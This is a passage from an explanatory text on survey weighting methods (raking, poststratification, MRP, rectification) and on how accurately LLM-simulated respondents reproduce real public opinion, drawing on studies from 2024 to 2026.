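Weighting always helps when the composition error and the within-cell error have the same sign. When they have opposite signs, it helps only if the composition error is more than twice as large as the within-cell error. A researcher without human answers can't tell which case applies. The raw figure in the example was better only because the two errors happened to offset each other, and on a different question the same sample's errors could easily add up instead.

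The within-cell error is zero if the people in each cell of the sample answer like the people in the same cell of the population. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption invariance. The paper also assumes overlap, which means that every kind of person in the population has some chance of appearing in the sample. Nonresponse can break invariance in an ordinary poll, and in a simulation invariance fails whenever the model gets a group's opinions wrong.

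The composition of a simulated panel can matter less than the way the model gives its answers. In Doudkin's tests of questions with several possible answers, the shares of individual traits in the panels were off by up to 5.4 percentage points. In one U.S. panel, asking the model for probabilities instead of ticks reduced the average error by 7.26 points. The reduction was almost the same, at 7.43 points, after Doudkin rebuilt the panel to match the trait combinations in the full set of personas it came from. Even with real respondents, weighting can do little when the chosen traits explain little of the opinion. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) cites a 2014 simulation of Korean election polls by Jang and colleagues, in which controlling for region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias.

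### Raking

Poststratification requires the population count for every combination of traits. Statistical offices often publish only the total for each trait, known as a margin. Raking needs only these margins. The researcher takes one trait at a time and multiplies the weights of everyone in category *k* by the same factor, so that the category's weighted total reaches its target $T_k$:

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\cdot\frac{T_k}{\sum_{j\in k}w_j}.$$

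Adjusting for the next trait usually disturbs the previous one, so the researcher repeats the cycle until all the margins match.

Suppose the sample in the example has 100 people and the population is half men and half women. The sample is already balanced by sex but not by education.

| | Men, no degree | Men, degree | Women, no degree | Women, degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
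| After adjusting education | 20.0 | 22.9 | 40.0 | 17.1 |
| After adjusting sex | 23.3 | 26.7 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
| After adjusting education again | 24.0 | 25.6 | 36.0 | 14.4 |

The first adjustment corrects education but leaves weighted totals of 42.9 men and 57.1 women. Adjusting for sex balances the two groups but moves the share without a degree to 58.3%. After the third adjustment, education matches the census exactly and men make up 49.6% of the weighted total. A few more rounds make the remaining gap negligible.

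Raking leaves the association between the traits unchanged. In the first row, the odds of having no degree are 10/40 for men and 20/30 for women, a ratio of 0.375, and the ratio is the same in the last row. If the sample has the wrong proportion of educated women relative to educated men, raking to these margins won't correct it. Random silicon sampling has a worse version of this problem because its traits are unrelated to one another. Its margins can match the population's perfectly while its combinations of traits are badly wrong.

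### Multilevel regression and poststratification

When an ordinary poll is divided by many traits, most cells contain few people or none, and their averages are too noisy to use. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) estimates opinion in each cell with a model that also uses information from similar cells. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) traces the method to Gelman and Little, who recast poststratification as a multilevel regression in 1997. In 2004, Park and colleagues combined the method with population counts to estimate opinion in each U.S. state from national polls.

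For a yes/no question, the regression step might describe support $\theta_s$ in cell *s* as

$$\log\frac{\theta_s}{1-\theta_s}=\beta_0+\alpha^{\text{age}}_{a(s)}+\alpha^{\text{edu}}_{e(s)}+\alpha^{\text{state}}_{r(s)},\qquad \alpha^{\text{state}}_{r}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2_{\text{state}}).$$

The cell for young graduates in Ohio gets an age effect, an education effect and a state effect. Ohio respondents of every age and education level contribute to the Ohio effect. The effects for each trait come from a shared bell curve whose width the model estimates from the data, so a state with few respondents stays close to the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In the simplest version, with one grouping and a numerical answer, the estimate for a group is

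$$\hat{\theta}_s=\lambda_s\,\bar{y}_s+(1-\lambda_s)\,\bar{y},\qquad \lambda_s=\frac{n_s}{n_s+\sigma_y^2/\sigma_\alpha^2}.$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the overall average, $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of answers within groups and $\sigma_\alpha^2$ is the variance between groups. If their ratio is 20, a group with 5 respondents gets 20% of its estimate from its own answers, and a group with 180 respondents gets 90%. The poststratification step then adds up the cell estimates by population count, as before:

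$$\hat{\mu}^{\text{MRP}}=\sum_s\frac{N_s}{N}\,\hat{\theta}_s.$$

Partial pooling can greatly reduce the number of respondents a survey needs. Kim drew small samples from a real Korean survey of media habits and estimated how many people in each of 14 sex and age groups used services such as YouTube. Partial pooling with 100 respondents was about as accurate as simple group averages with 400. With the smallest samples, raking sometimes couldn't match all its target margins at once.

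The adjustments can be large. Giordano and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 4,364 married women recruited through Twitter, 46% of whom had kept their surname. Adjusting the sample to match the U.S. population by age, education, state and decade of marriage lowered the figure to 26% with raking and 29% with MRP. Raking gave some respondents weights above 30, which made its estimate more variable. Since both methods assume invariance, their agreement doesn't show that either figure is correct.

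Like poststratification, MRP requires the population count for every combination of traits in the model. *Bounding MrP* (2026) notes that public census tables often lack these counts, and proposes calculating the lowest and highest estimates consistent with the published margins. In two well-known applications, this range was narrow enough to be informative and was often more accurate than MRP restricted to the coarser combinations that the census did publish.

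MRP helps less when all the respondents are simulated. Pooling is meant to compensate for a lack of data in small cells, but a researcher can simulate as many respondents as a cell needs. Pooling also moves each cell's estimate towards those of other simulated cells, so it can't correct a mistake the model makes in all of them. Kim cites a 2026 study by Gordon and colleagues that applied the same MRP procedure to simulated respondents and a human sample. Poststratification left the remaining error in the simulated distributions unchanged. MRP is more promising when simulated answers are one input to a regression on real respondents.

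### Which population to match

All these methods treat the census or survey figures as correct, but official sources differ and populations change. Song and Hong measured how much this matters for Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million fictional people that NVIDIA released in April 2026. They divided the records into 204 cells by sex, age group and province, and compared the cells' shares with official statistics using total variation distance.

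The dataset's distance from South Korea's resident register for April 2026 was 1.81 percentage points, so the share of any group made up of these cells differs between the two by at most that much. This equals the margin of error of a random survey of about 2,900 people. The distance from the 2024 census count of Korean nationals was 0.56 points, equivalent to a survey of about 30,000. Even a perfect generator would be about 0.5 points from the census on average, because of chance variation in a million random draws.

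The register lists Korean nationals at their registered address, including those who live abroad, while the census figure covers nationals who usually live in the country. Adding foreign residents to the 2024 census count raised the distance from 0.56 to 1.42 points.

The choice of date affected the match as much as the choice of definition. Across 19 monthly editions of the register, the dataset's distance from the register ranged from 0.75 to 2.22 points. The register's own distribution moved by 1.60 points between January 2025 and April 2026, as the population aged. Compared with the April 2026 register, the dataset seemed to be missing older people, with 15.2% of its records aged 70 or over against 16.3% in the register. This gap almost disappeared when the dataset was compared with the January 2025 register. The close match with the census was also temporary, since the dataset's distance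 from the 2025 census count of nationals was 1.39 points.

| Reference distribution | Distance before raking | Distance after raking |
|---|---|---|
| Resident register, April 2026 | 1.81 points | 0.73 points |
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.68 points |
| Resident register, October 2024 | 0.83 points | 0.70 points |
| Census, Korean nationals, 2024 | 0.56 points | 0.54 points |

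Raking helped most where the margins had drifted furthest. It also made the choice of month less important, cutting the spread across the 19 editions from 1.47 points to 0.27. The remaining distance comes from combinations of traits, which raking doesn't match. Poststratification necessarily reduced this distance to zero because every cell contained at least 246 records. With single years of age instead of age groups, 25 of the 2,754 cells were empty.

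Song and Hong conclude that the right reference is the population the researcher wants to represent. For a Korean election poll, that is the electorate, for which pollsters use the resident register. Weighting can't make the dataset represent the whole electorate, because 18-year-olds can vote and the youngest people in the dataset are 19. When Kim used personas from the same dataset to simulate a survey group aged 10 to 19, every simulated member was 19.

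These distances produce small errors compared with those a model can make within cells. Song and Hong did not test any opinions, but their measure, the total variation distance, can be used to calculate the largest error that a wrong composition could cause. The composition error can't exceed that distance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest cell averages. In the example with degrees, the limit is 0.30 × 20 points, or 6 points, which is exactly the composition error. With the same 20-point gap, the Korean dataset's composition error against the April 2026 register would be at most 0.36 points. A model that misjudges every group by 5 points in the same direction would put the overall estimate off by 5 points.

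### Equal weights against population weights

In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues at Amazon (2026) estimated answers to 2,088 survey questions across 131 countries, without using any opinion data to build their estimates. They found that giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by population. Population weighting would give the correct total if the model's answers for each group and the population shares were both right.

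For each question and country, a language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant. Age and gender are always included. The software forms every combination of these traits and multiplies their published shares to get each group's weight, which assumes that the traits are independent. It removes combinations with a zero share, and the language model then discards those it classifies as implausible. About a third of the original combinations remain. For each remaining group, the model writes a typical persona and up to three different views that the persona might hold. A second model reads each view and assigns probabilities to the answer options. The group's distribution, $D_i$, is the average of these probabilities over the views.

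With *n* groups and population weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, Wu and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

$$P_{\text{population}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i D_i,\qquad P_{\text{equal}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i,\qquad P_{\text{inverse}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1-w_i}{n-1}\,D_i.$$

They scored the results with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the predicted distribution $\hat{P}$ and the real one *P* with their average, *A*:

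$$d_{\text{JS}}(P,\hat{P})=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,A)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\hat{P}\,\|\,A)}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and, unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, never infinite.

| Model assigning the probabilities | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.288 | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.275 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
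| Qwen3 14B | 0.284 | 0.276 | 0.276 |

When there are many groups, the inverse weights are nearly equal. With 30 groups, one that makes up 12% of the population gets an inverse weight of 3.0% and a tiny group gets 3.4%, compared with an equal weight of 3.3%. The last two columns therefore agree closely because of the formula, and their agreement isn't separate evidence against population weights.

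Wu and colleagues suggest that equal weights did better because the model's estimates were worse for larger groups. Their evidence is weak. The correlation between a group's weight and its error ranged from −0.006 to 0.059 on the full set of questions, depending on the country's wealth and development, and reached 0.137 on a subset about health and the environment. They also measured each group's error against the whole country's opinion, so a group with unusual views would count as badly predicted even if the model had predicted its views perfectly.

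The population weights may be partly at fault, since multiplying separate shares doesn't give the true size of a group. Equal weights might also help by giving more influence to small groups with different views, which would spread out a prediction that was too concentrated on one option. Wu and colleagues don't present equal weighting as a generally correct way to estimate a population's opinion. The identity doesn't justify it, and its result depends on how the researcher draws the groups, since splitting one group into two doubles its influence.

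How the model represented each group mattered much more than the weights. The researchers compared the full method, which generated several views per group, with a version that generated only one. They used Qwen2.5 7B with equal weights, on questions for which they had individual survey records. The average distance from national opinion was 0.211 with several views and 0.314 with one, a difference more than ten times the largest gap between the weighting schemes. The additional views also reduced the average distance from the real answers of individual groups, from 0.381 to 0.267.

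## How close weighted simulated samples come to real public opinion

On September 30, 2026, Pew Research Center published a test of whether AI-generated survey data can reproduce the results of high-quality polls. The test used digital twins, simulated respondents that each copy a particular person's profile. The twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026). They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026).

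A set of digital twins has the same mix of backgrounds as the people it copies, so weighting can correct little. Most of the error must be within-cell error, which comes from the answers the model gives for each kind of person.

In May, Pew Research Center summarised earlier studies, including some of its own. It reported that AI estimates tended to stereotype groups, represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understated how much people disagree. Pew added that AI may eventually imitate people more accurately.

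### Fourteen Senate races

Many tests score a model on polls or elections that its training data may have covered, so a good score can reflect memorized results. The polling firm Verasight avoided this by freezing its simulated forecasts five weeks before the U.S. midterm elections of November 2026. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races.

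The researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million population cells, which they had adjusted to the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, then estimated the probabilities of how each persona would vote. The table below compares the resulting forecasts with polling averages from the same day. The errors are in the two-party margin, the gap between the Democratic and Republican shares.

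| | Simulated samples | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. An error in the margin is twice the error in either party's share, so 8.3 points corresponds to about 4 points of vote share. The squared error also splits into two parts:

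$$\text{RMSE}^2=b^2+s^2,$$

where *b* is the average error across the races and *s* is the spread of the individual errors around that average. For the simulated samples, *s* is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, and for the polls it is 5.2. A shift towards Republicans that was common to all the races therefore accounts for almost half of the simulated samples' squared error. Without that shift in either method, the two would have been less than a point apart.

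The polls did better, but 14 races are too few to show how much better, and Verasight scored both methods on preliminary returns. Verasight also sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Some of the simulation's accuracy must come from the population table used to create the personas. That table was adjusted to the 2024 results, so it already reflects much of what makes one electorate more Republican than another. The adjustment could also explain part of the error towards Republicans, if voters moved towards the Democrats after 2024.

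Verasight also compared its simulated results for demographic groups with estimates from the CNN Voter Poll. The simulated samples mostly got the direction of the differences right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made the differences too small. The largest errors were among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Argyle and colleagues had found that GPT-3, a much older model, had a similar weakness with independents, whose party doesn't determine their vote.

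### Errors that cancel in the total

Errors for demographic groups can be much larger than the error for the whole population. In 2025, Verasight compared several models with real polling on approval of President Donald Trump and on the generic ballot, which asks which party's candidate people would support for Congress. The models were off by 4 to 23 percentage points, according to results quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The error averaged about 8 points across the main demographic groups, but was as large as 15 points for some, such as Black respondents on disapproval of Trump. For the smallest groups, it could reach 30 points, according to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*.

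THESEUS, a digital-twin system tested later, was also less accurate for party groups than for the whole public. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports an average error of 6.6 points for the whole public, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The model pulled every group towards an even split. When two parties lean opposite ways, this produces errors with opposite signs, which partly cancel in the total.

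These results seem to contradict Pew's. Verasight found group differences that were too small, both in this test and in the Senate races, whereas Pew found them exaggerated. This may be because the researchers obtained the answers in different ways. In this invented example, 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are equal in size.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Total |
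|---|---|---|---|---|
| True support | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 55% |
| Every simulated respondent gives the group's likelier answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
| The model states probabilities halfway between the truth and 50% | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 52.5% |

The model in the second row correctly identifies which side each party favours but makes each party unanimous. Sun and colleagues' simulated parties were also almost unanimous. In the third row, the model's answers are hedged, which makes the parties too similar. The Senate forecasts, which used stated probabilities, fit this pattern. Both errors nearly disappear in the national total, so a researcher who checked only that figure would see a miss of 5 points or less and conclude that the simulation worked.

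The political direction of the error also varies. Even the best model in the 2025 test overstated disapproval of Trump, but the Senate forecasts were too favourable to Republicans. So researchers can't correct simulated samples by subtracting a fixed left lean.

### Too little variety

Simulated members of a group can disagree with each other less than real members do, as Bisbee and colleagues documented in 2024. They had ChatGPT answer as the respondents to the American National Election Studies and rate social and political groups on feeling thermometers, where 0 is cold and 100 is warm. The overall averages looked much like the real ones, but the ratings varied far less. The same prompt also gave different results over three months.

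The lack of variety matters most to researchers who study how opinions relate to people's traits. They usually estimate a regression coefficient, which measures how much an answer changes with one trait when the other traits stay the same. In Bisbee and colleagues' data, 48% of the coefficients were wrong, with the sign reversed in 32% of cases, according to the summary in *AI-generated survey data*. With a reversed sign, a study might conclude that older people feel warmer towards a group when they feel colder.

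Doudkin found the same shortage in 2026 and traced part of it to the personas. Each panel had 500 simulated respondents, but they were described by only four traits, which produced just 57 to 120 distinct prompts. A model gave almost the same answer each time it received the same prompt. When Doudkin treated the 500 respondents as independent, the uncertainty intervals were too narrow by a median factor of 2.27. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a panel of 500 contained roughly as much information as 100 independent respondents.

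A larger panel barely reduces the error. When Verasight increased the number of THESEUS respondents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points. By the usual formula, a poll of 5,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Reporting this margin for a simulated survey would be badly misleading, because almost all of the survey's error comes from the model.

Minority views can disappear. When Doudkin asked simulated Germans to choose up to two important issues, two of the three models produced nobody who chose immigration, though 23% of real respondents did. None of the models produced anyone who chose government debt, which 12% of real respondents named. In one German panel, the options that no simulated respondent picked accounted for more than half of real respondents' choices (108 of the 192 percentage points across all options). Such a panel can still have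 a fairly low average error, because each missing option adds only its own small share.

Efforts to predict individuals better can make this worse. In November 2026, Huang and Lee found that prompt changes that raised agreement with individual respondents could worsen the match with the overall distribution. Their question about whether vaccines are safe shows why the two goals conflict. Suppose a model knows that 70% of people agree, 26% are neutral and 4% disagree, but can't tell who holds which view. If it predicts "agree" for everyone, it is right about 70% of the people and the distribution is badly wrong. If it draws answers at random in the true proportions, it gets the distribution right, but it is right about only

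$$0.70^2+0.26^2+0.04^2\approx 56\%$$

of the people. A researcher who chooses prompts by individual accuracy will tend to choose those that erase minority opinions.

### Respondents who resemble nobody

A simulated sample can also match the public on every question and still consist of unrealistic people. Suppose half the public answers yes to all four questions in a survey and the other half answers no to all four. A simulation that picks each answer by coin flip reproduces the even split on every question. But real people give only 2 of the 16 possible combinations of answers, so seven in eight simulated respondents have a combination that nobody holds.

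*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared 2,012 World Values Survey respondents with simulated counterparts on 27 questions and found that their answer patterns overlapped only around 40% of the time. The averages for the whole sample were off by about 0.4 standard deviations of the answers, which the paper describes as moderately faithful. By a pollster's standards, this is a large error. If opinion follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations would turn a 50–50 split into about 65–35.

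A more direct test compares complete sets of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, used 100 questions each from the U.S. part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They divided the real respondents into overlapping groups by up to eight traits. For each group, a model simulated 100 respondents with the same traits, answering the questions one at a time. The prompt included up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers so later answers could be consistent with them.

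The researchers then looked for each real person's nearest match. Let $\delta(u;S)$ be the distance from person *u* to the most similar person in a set *S*, averaged over the questions. With *H* for the humans and *G* for the generated respondents, the respondent coverage gap is

$$\text{RCG}=\frac{\text{95th percentile of }\delta(u;G)\text{ over all }u\in H}{\text{95th percentile of }\delta(u;H)\text{ over all }u\in H}.$$

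The denominator measures how far people are from their nearest match among the other people in the group. A ratio near 1 means the simulated sample covers the group about as well as another sample of real people would. At 1.3, the poorly covered people are 30% further from their nearest simulated respondent than from their nearest human match.

The numerator of a second measure, the off-support ratio, is the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest human. A value above 1 means that some simulated respondents are unusually far from any real person. When the coverage gap is above 1 and the off-support ratio is below 1, the simulated respondents cluster around typical people and leave out less typical ones.

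| Source of the respondents | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | Coverage gap, election study | Off-support ratio, election study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.27 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
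| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.98 |

The last two rows are simple statistical baselines. Independent draws pick each answer at random from the group's real answers to that question, like the coin in the example. A Gaussian copula also reproduces the correlation between answers to each pair of questions. All six language models covered the real respondents less well than independent draws did. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite clustered around typical profiles, while GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3.5 9B also produced simulated people unlike the real respondents.

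The comparison favours the baselines, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. They present the baselines as a reference for what is possible with access to the group's answers. The main test also used smaller models with little or no reasoning. Some individual models came close to independent draws or beat them when the researchers used a stronger model, allowed more reasoning, or put all the earlier answers in the prompt, but no setting they tried beat the copula.

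More common checks miss the problem. One measure compares the correlations between questions in the simulated and real samples. Independent draws scored about as well on it as one half of the real sample does when compared with the other half, even though the answers in independent draws are unrelated within a group. Park and colleagues, who built digital twins from interviews, also noted that twins can predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes vary together across the sample.

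### What weighting adds

Weighting can repair only the part of an error that comes from a wrong mix of people. The Korean personas, which include no one under 19, help show how large that part is. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared two models' answers with a real survey of media use whose youngest age group was 10 to 19. The simulated answers for that group seemed very inaccurate, but comparing them only with real 19-year-olds removed about half of the apparent error for Gemini and a quarter for EXAONE.

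The average error across the survey was 14 to 19 percentage points, which the study describes as a systematic bias specific to each model. Weighting does not remove this kind of bias, so it remains in the final estimate, as it did in Gordon and colleagues' MRP test.

Kumagae and Kaneko's results show roughly what even a perfect match on the answers would achieve. They adjusted each model's output until its answers to every question matched the group's real distribution. This goes much further than matching a census because it uses the opinions themselves. The coverage gap on the election study fell to between 1.18 and 1.23, just below the 1.25 for independent draws and well above the copula's 1.09.

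Human samples can also disagree after weighting. Researchers at the London School of Economics and Electric Twin, a company that sells simulated audiences, compared several online survey platforms. They used the same recruitment targets for every sample and the same weighting by age, gender, education and voting history, CMOtech UK reports. Voting intention still differed by as much as 20 points between platforms. Most of the differences came from who was in the samples, according to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*. The people on each platform must therefore have differed in ways those four traits didn't capture.

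The same study is among the most favourable to simulation. On most questions, Electric Twin's simulated audience fell within the range of the human samples. That is a fair comparison for a company choosing between a simulation and an online panel, but a range of up to 20 points is easy to fall within, and a simulated result inside it could still be far from the true figure.

### Where simulated samples do well

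Simulated samples are most accurate on questions that pollsters ask often. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on the generic ballot, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. News coverage and published polls give a model plenty of information about the familiar questions. Doudkin's direct queries showed that a model can use that information without simulating anybody.

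Doudkin tried to rule out this explanation by testing three narrow demographic groups whose results nobody had published. The national figures would have been off by 7.0 points on average as estimates for these groups, and neither the simulated panels nor direct questions about each group did better. Three groups are a small test, but a simulation would be most useful in cases like these, where no published answer exists.

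The error also varies by topic. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, one of the two procedures had an average error of 0.33 standard deviations on moral questions and 0.60 on immigration. The largest errors were on questions about whether immigrants fill important jobs, whether they strengthen cultural diversity and whether the country should offer asylum.

Simulated votes are more accurate when the persona includes political attitudes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a study of vote choice in 2024 by Sen and colleagues, in which adding traits such as party identification and ideology had the strongest and most consistent effect on accuracy. This fits the older results with GPT-3. But switching to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and adding voter turnout and a measure of attitudes did not reliably improve accuracy in *Synthetic Sampling Report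 II*, where Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulated answers with a survey of 1,500 adults.

Simulations of individuals are most accurate when they are built from detailed information about a real person. Researchers usually report the relative accuracy of these "digital twins", which is the twin's accuracy divided by how often people repeat their own answers when asked again. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey for twins built from transcripts of interviews with more than 1,000 people. Another project built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. Their accuracy was 72% on questions the researchers had held back, and their relative accuracy was 88%, which implies that the people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time.

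These scores are much better than any obtained from a short list of census traits, but the method still has the cost of a survey because someone has to interview each person first. Each twin represents only the person interviewed. High individual accuracy also doesn't guarantee a realistic distribution, as the vaccine example shows.

The online survey platform Prolific surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics and interviewed participants. It then tried to reproduce their answers with no personal information, with demographic traits, and with traits plus interview transcripts. Prolific concluded that simulation suits exploratory research into the direction of opinion but can't replace measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Prolific's business is recruiting human participants, so its commercial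 interest is the opposite of Electric Twin's.

Other results, including the group differences in the Senate forecasts, support this distinction between direction and size. In an exploratory analysis of thirty demographic groups, Doudkin found that models could to some extent rank the groups by how common an answer was, but their percentages were biased. A simulated sample can therefore help a researcher guess, before any fieldwork, which groups will support a policy more, but measuring the level of support requires real respondents.

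## Correcting simulated opinion with a small human survey

Census weights can't remove within-cell error, and a researcher can't measure it without human answers. By asking a small sample of real people the same question, the researcher can measure and remove the error. Published polls can also help if they cover the same question or a related one.

### Rectification

Rectification, also known as prediction-powered inference, adjusts a simulated average by the average gap between real and simulated answers. The researcher needs a small human sample of *n* people and a much larger set of *N* personas that represents the same population. The model answers for everyone in both sets, so each real respondent has a simulated counterpart. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, write the estimate as

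$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda\,\hat{y}_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-\lambda\,\hat{y}_j\right).$$

Here $y_j$ is a real answer, $\hat{y}$ is a simulated one, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

Suppose 48% of 100 real respondents support a policy. The model predicts 60% support among these people and 62% among 10,000 personas that match the census. The average gap is 48 − 60 = −12 points, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 62 − 12 = 50%. With λ = 0.5, both model predictions are halved, and the estimate is 31 + (48 − 30) = 49%.

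Rearranging the formula makes the model's role clearer:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda=\bar{y}+\lambda\left(\bar{\hat{y}}_N-\bar{\hat{y}}_n\right).$$

The estimate starts from the human average, 48%, and adds the difference between the model's two averages. In the example, the model predicts from people's backgrounds that support for the policy is 2 points lower among the 100 people than in the population, so the estimate rises to 50%. If the model overstates everyone's support by 12 points, the error appears in both of its averages and cancels out.

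A biased model can therefore be useful, but only if its predictions help to distinguish supporters from opponents. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, express the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of respondents an ordinary survey would need for the same precision. If *N* is very large and the predictions are well scaled, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1-R^2},$$

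where *R*² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the model predicts. An *R*² of 0.10 makes 100 respondents worth about 111. Doubling the sample's value would take an *R*² of 0.50, which is far out of reach for most opinion questions.

### What rectification adds to the human sample

Krsteski and colleagues tested the method with 100 real respondents on each of three questions. One asked what people had eaten the day before, another compared their standard of living with their parents', and the third asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions. The researchers used four small models and four ways of generating answers, two of which involved fine-tuning. Without correction, the simulated averages missed the true ones by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. After rectification, with λ chosen to minimise the estimated variance, the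 error fell to between 2.8% and 5.4%.

Most of that improvement comes from the human sample. On the Supreme Court question, the chosen λ averaged about 0.05, which makes the estimate almost identical to the average of the 100 people. The effective sample size rose by 1.0% to 2.6%, or one to three respondents. Answers to this question ranged from 1 to 4 with a true average of 3.57, so the standard error of a random sample of 100 can't be more than 2.9% of that average. The rectified estimates were off by 3.1% to 7.7%, so there is no sign that they were more accurate than the average of the 100 people alone.

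The largest gain in effective sample size was 14%, on the diet question. Setting λ to 1 reduced the effective sample size by 32% to 43% on average, because subtracting poor predictions from people's answers adds more noise than it removes.

Rectification corrects the overall average but can leave estimates for individual groups wrong. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the simulated diets, the error fell in six of the seven groups they checked but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Correcting each group separately would require enough real respondents in each one.

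The correction must also use different respondents from those used to fine-tune the model, because a model's errors on its own training examples are misleadingly small. When 1,000 human responses to the diet question were split between the two, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction.

Wei and Zhu ran a larger test that included survey weights. They took 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, which had 3,544 respondents, and used American Community Survey records of about 3.4 million people as the large file. The best language-model predictions raised the effective sample size by an average of 2.8%, equivalent to about 100 more respondents. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier waves of the survey raised it by 7.5%, or about 265 respondents. Wei and Zhu think language models are useful mainly for new questions that have no earlier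 answers.

The method assumes that the survey and the large file represent the same population after weighting. It doesn't correct any nonresponse bias left in the human answers.

### Counting a simulation as extra respondents

Rectification needs a prediction for each person. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, use only the share of the population that a model predicts for each answer. They treat this prediction, *c*, as if it came from *r* extra people and average it with the real share $\bar{x}$:

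$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{n\,\bar{x}+r\,c}{n+r}.$$

A simulation is worth *r* respondents if its squared error, averaged over many questions, equals that of *r* people drawn at random. For a question with true shares $\theta_k$, this means

$$r=\frac{\sum_k\theta_k(1-\theta_k)}{\sum_k(c_k-\theta_k)^2},$$

with the numerator and the denominator each averaged over the questions. If the public splits 60 to 40, the numerator is 0.48. A simulation that misses both shares by 10 points has a denominator of 0.02 and is worth 24 respondents.

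Sixteen models were each worth between 7 and 49 human respondents on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained. All sixteen together were worth only 50, because they mostly made the same mistakes. These figures are averages, and accuracy varied widely between questions. In older surveys, the tenth of questions that the best model predicted worst accounted for half of its squared error.

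Pooling adds the equivalent of a fixed number of respondents, while rectification adds a percentage. The best simulation on the older surveys was worth 23 respondents, so pooling it with a survey of 100 people adds 23. Rectification with the 2.8% gain from the General Social Survey would add about 3. In a survey of 3,544 people, pooling still adds 23, and rectification adds about 100. Pooling therefore looks better for small surveys, but it leaves part of the model's bias in the estimate, and the researcher has to guess *r* from similar past questions.

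### Borrowing a correction from other groups or countries

Sometimes a poll has measured the whole public's opinion but has too few respondents in a particular group. Bang and colleagues correct the simulated figure for the group, $c_g$, by the model's known error for the whole public:

$$\hat{\theta}_g=c_g+(\theta_{\text{all}}-c_{\text{all}}).$$

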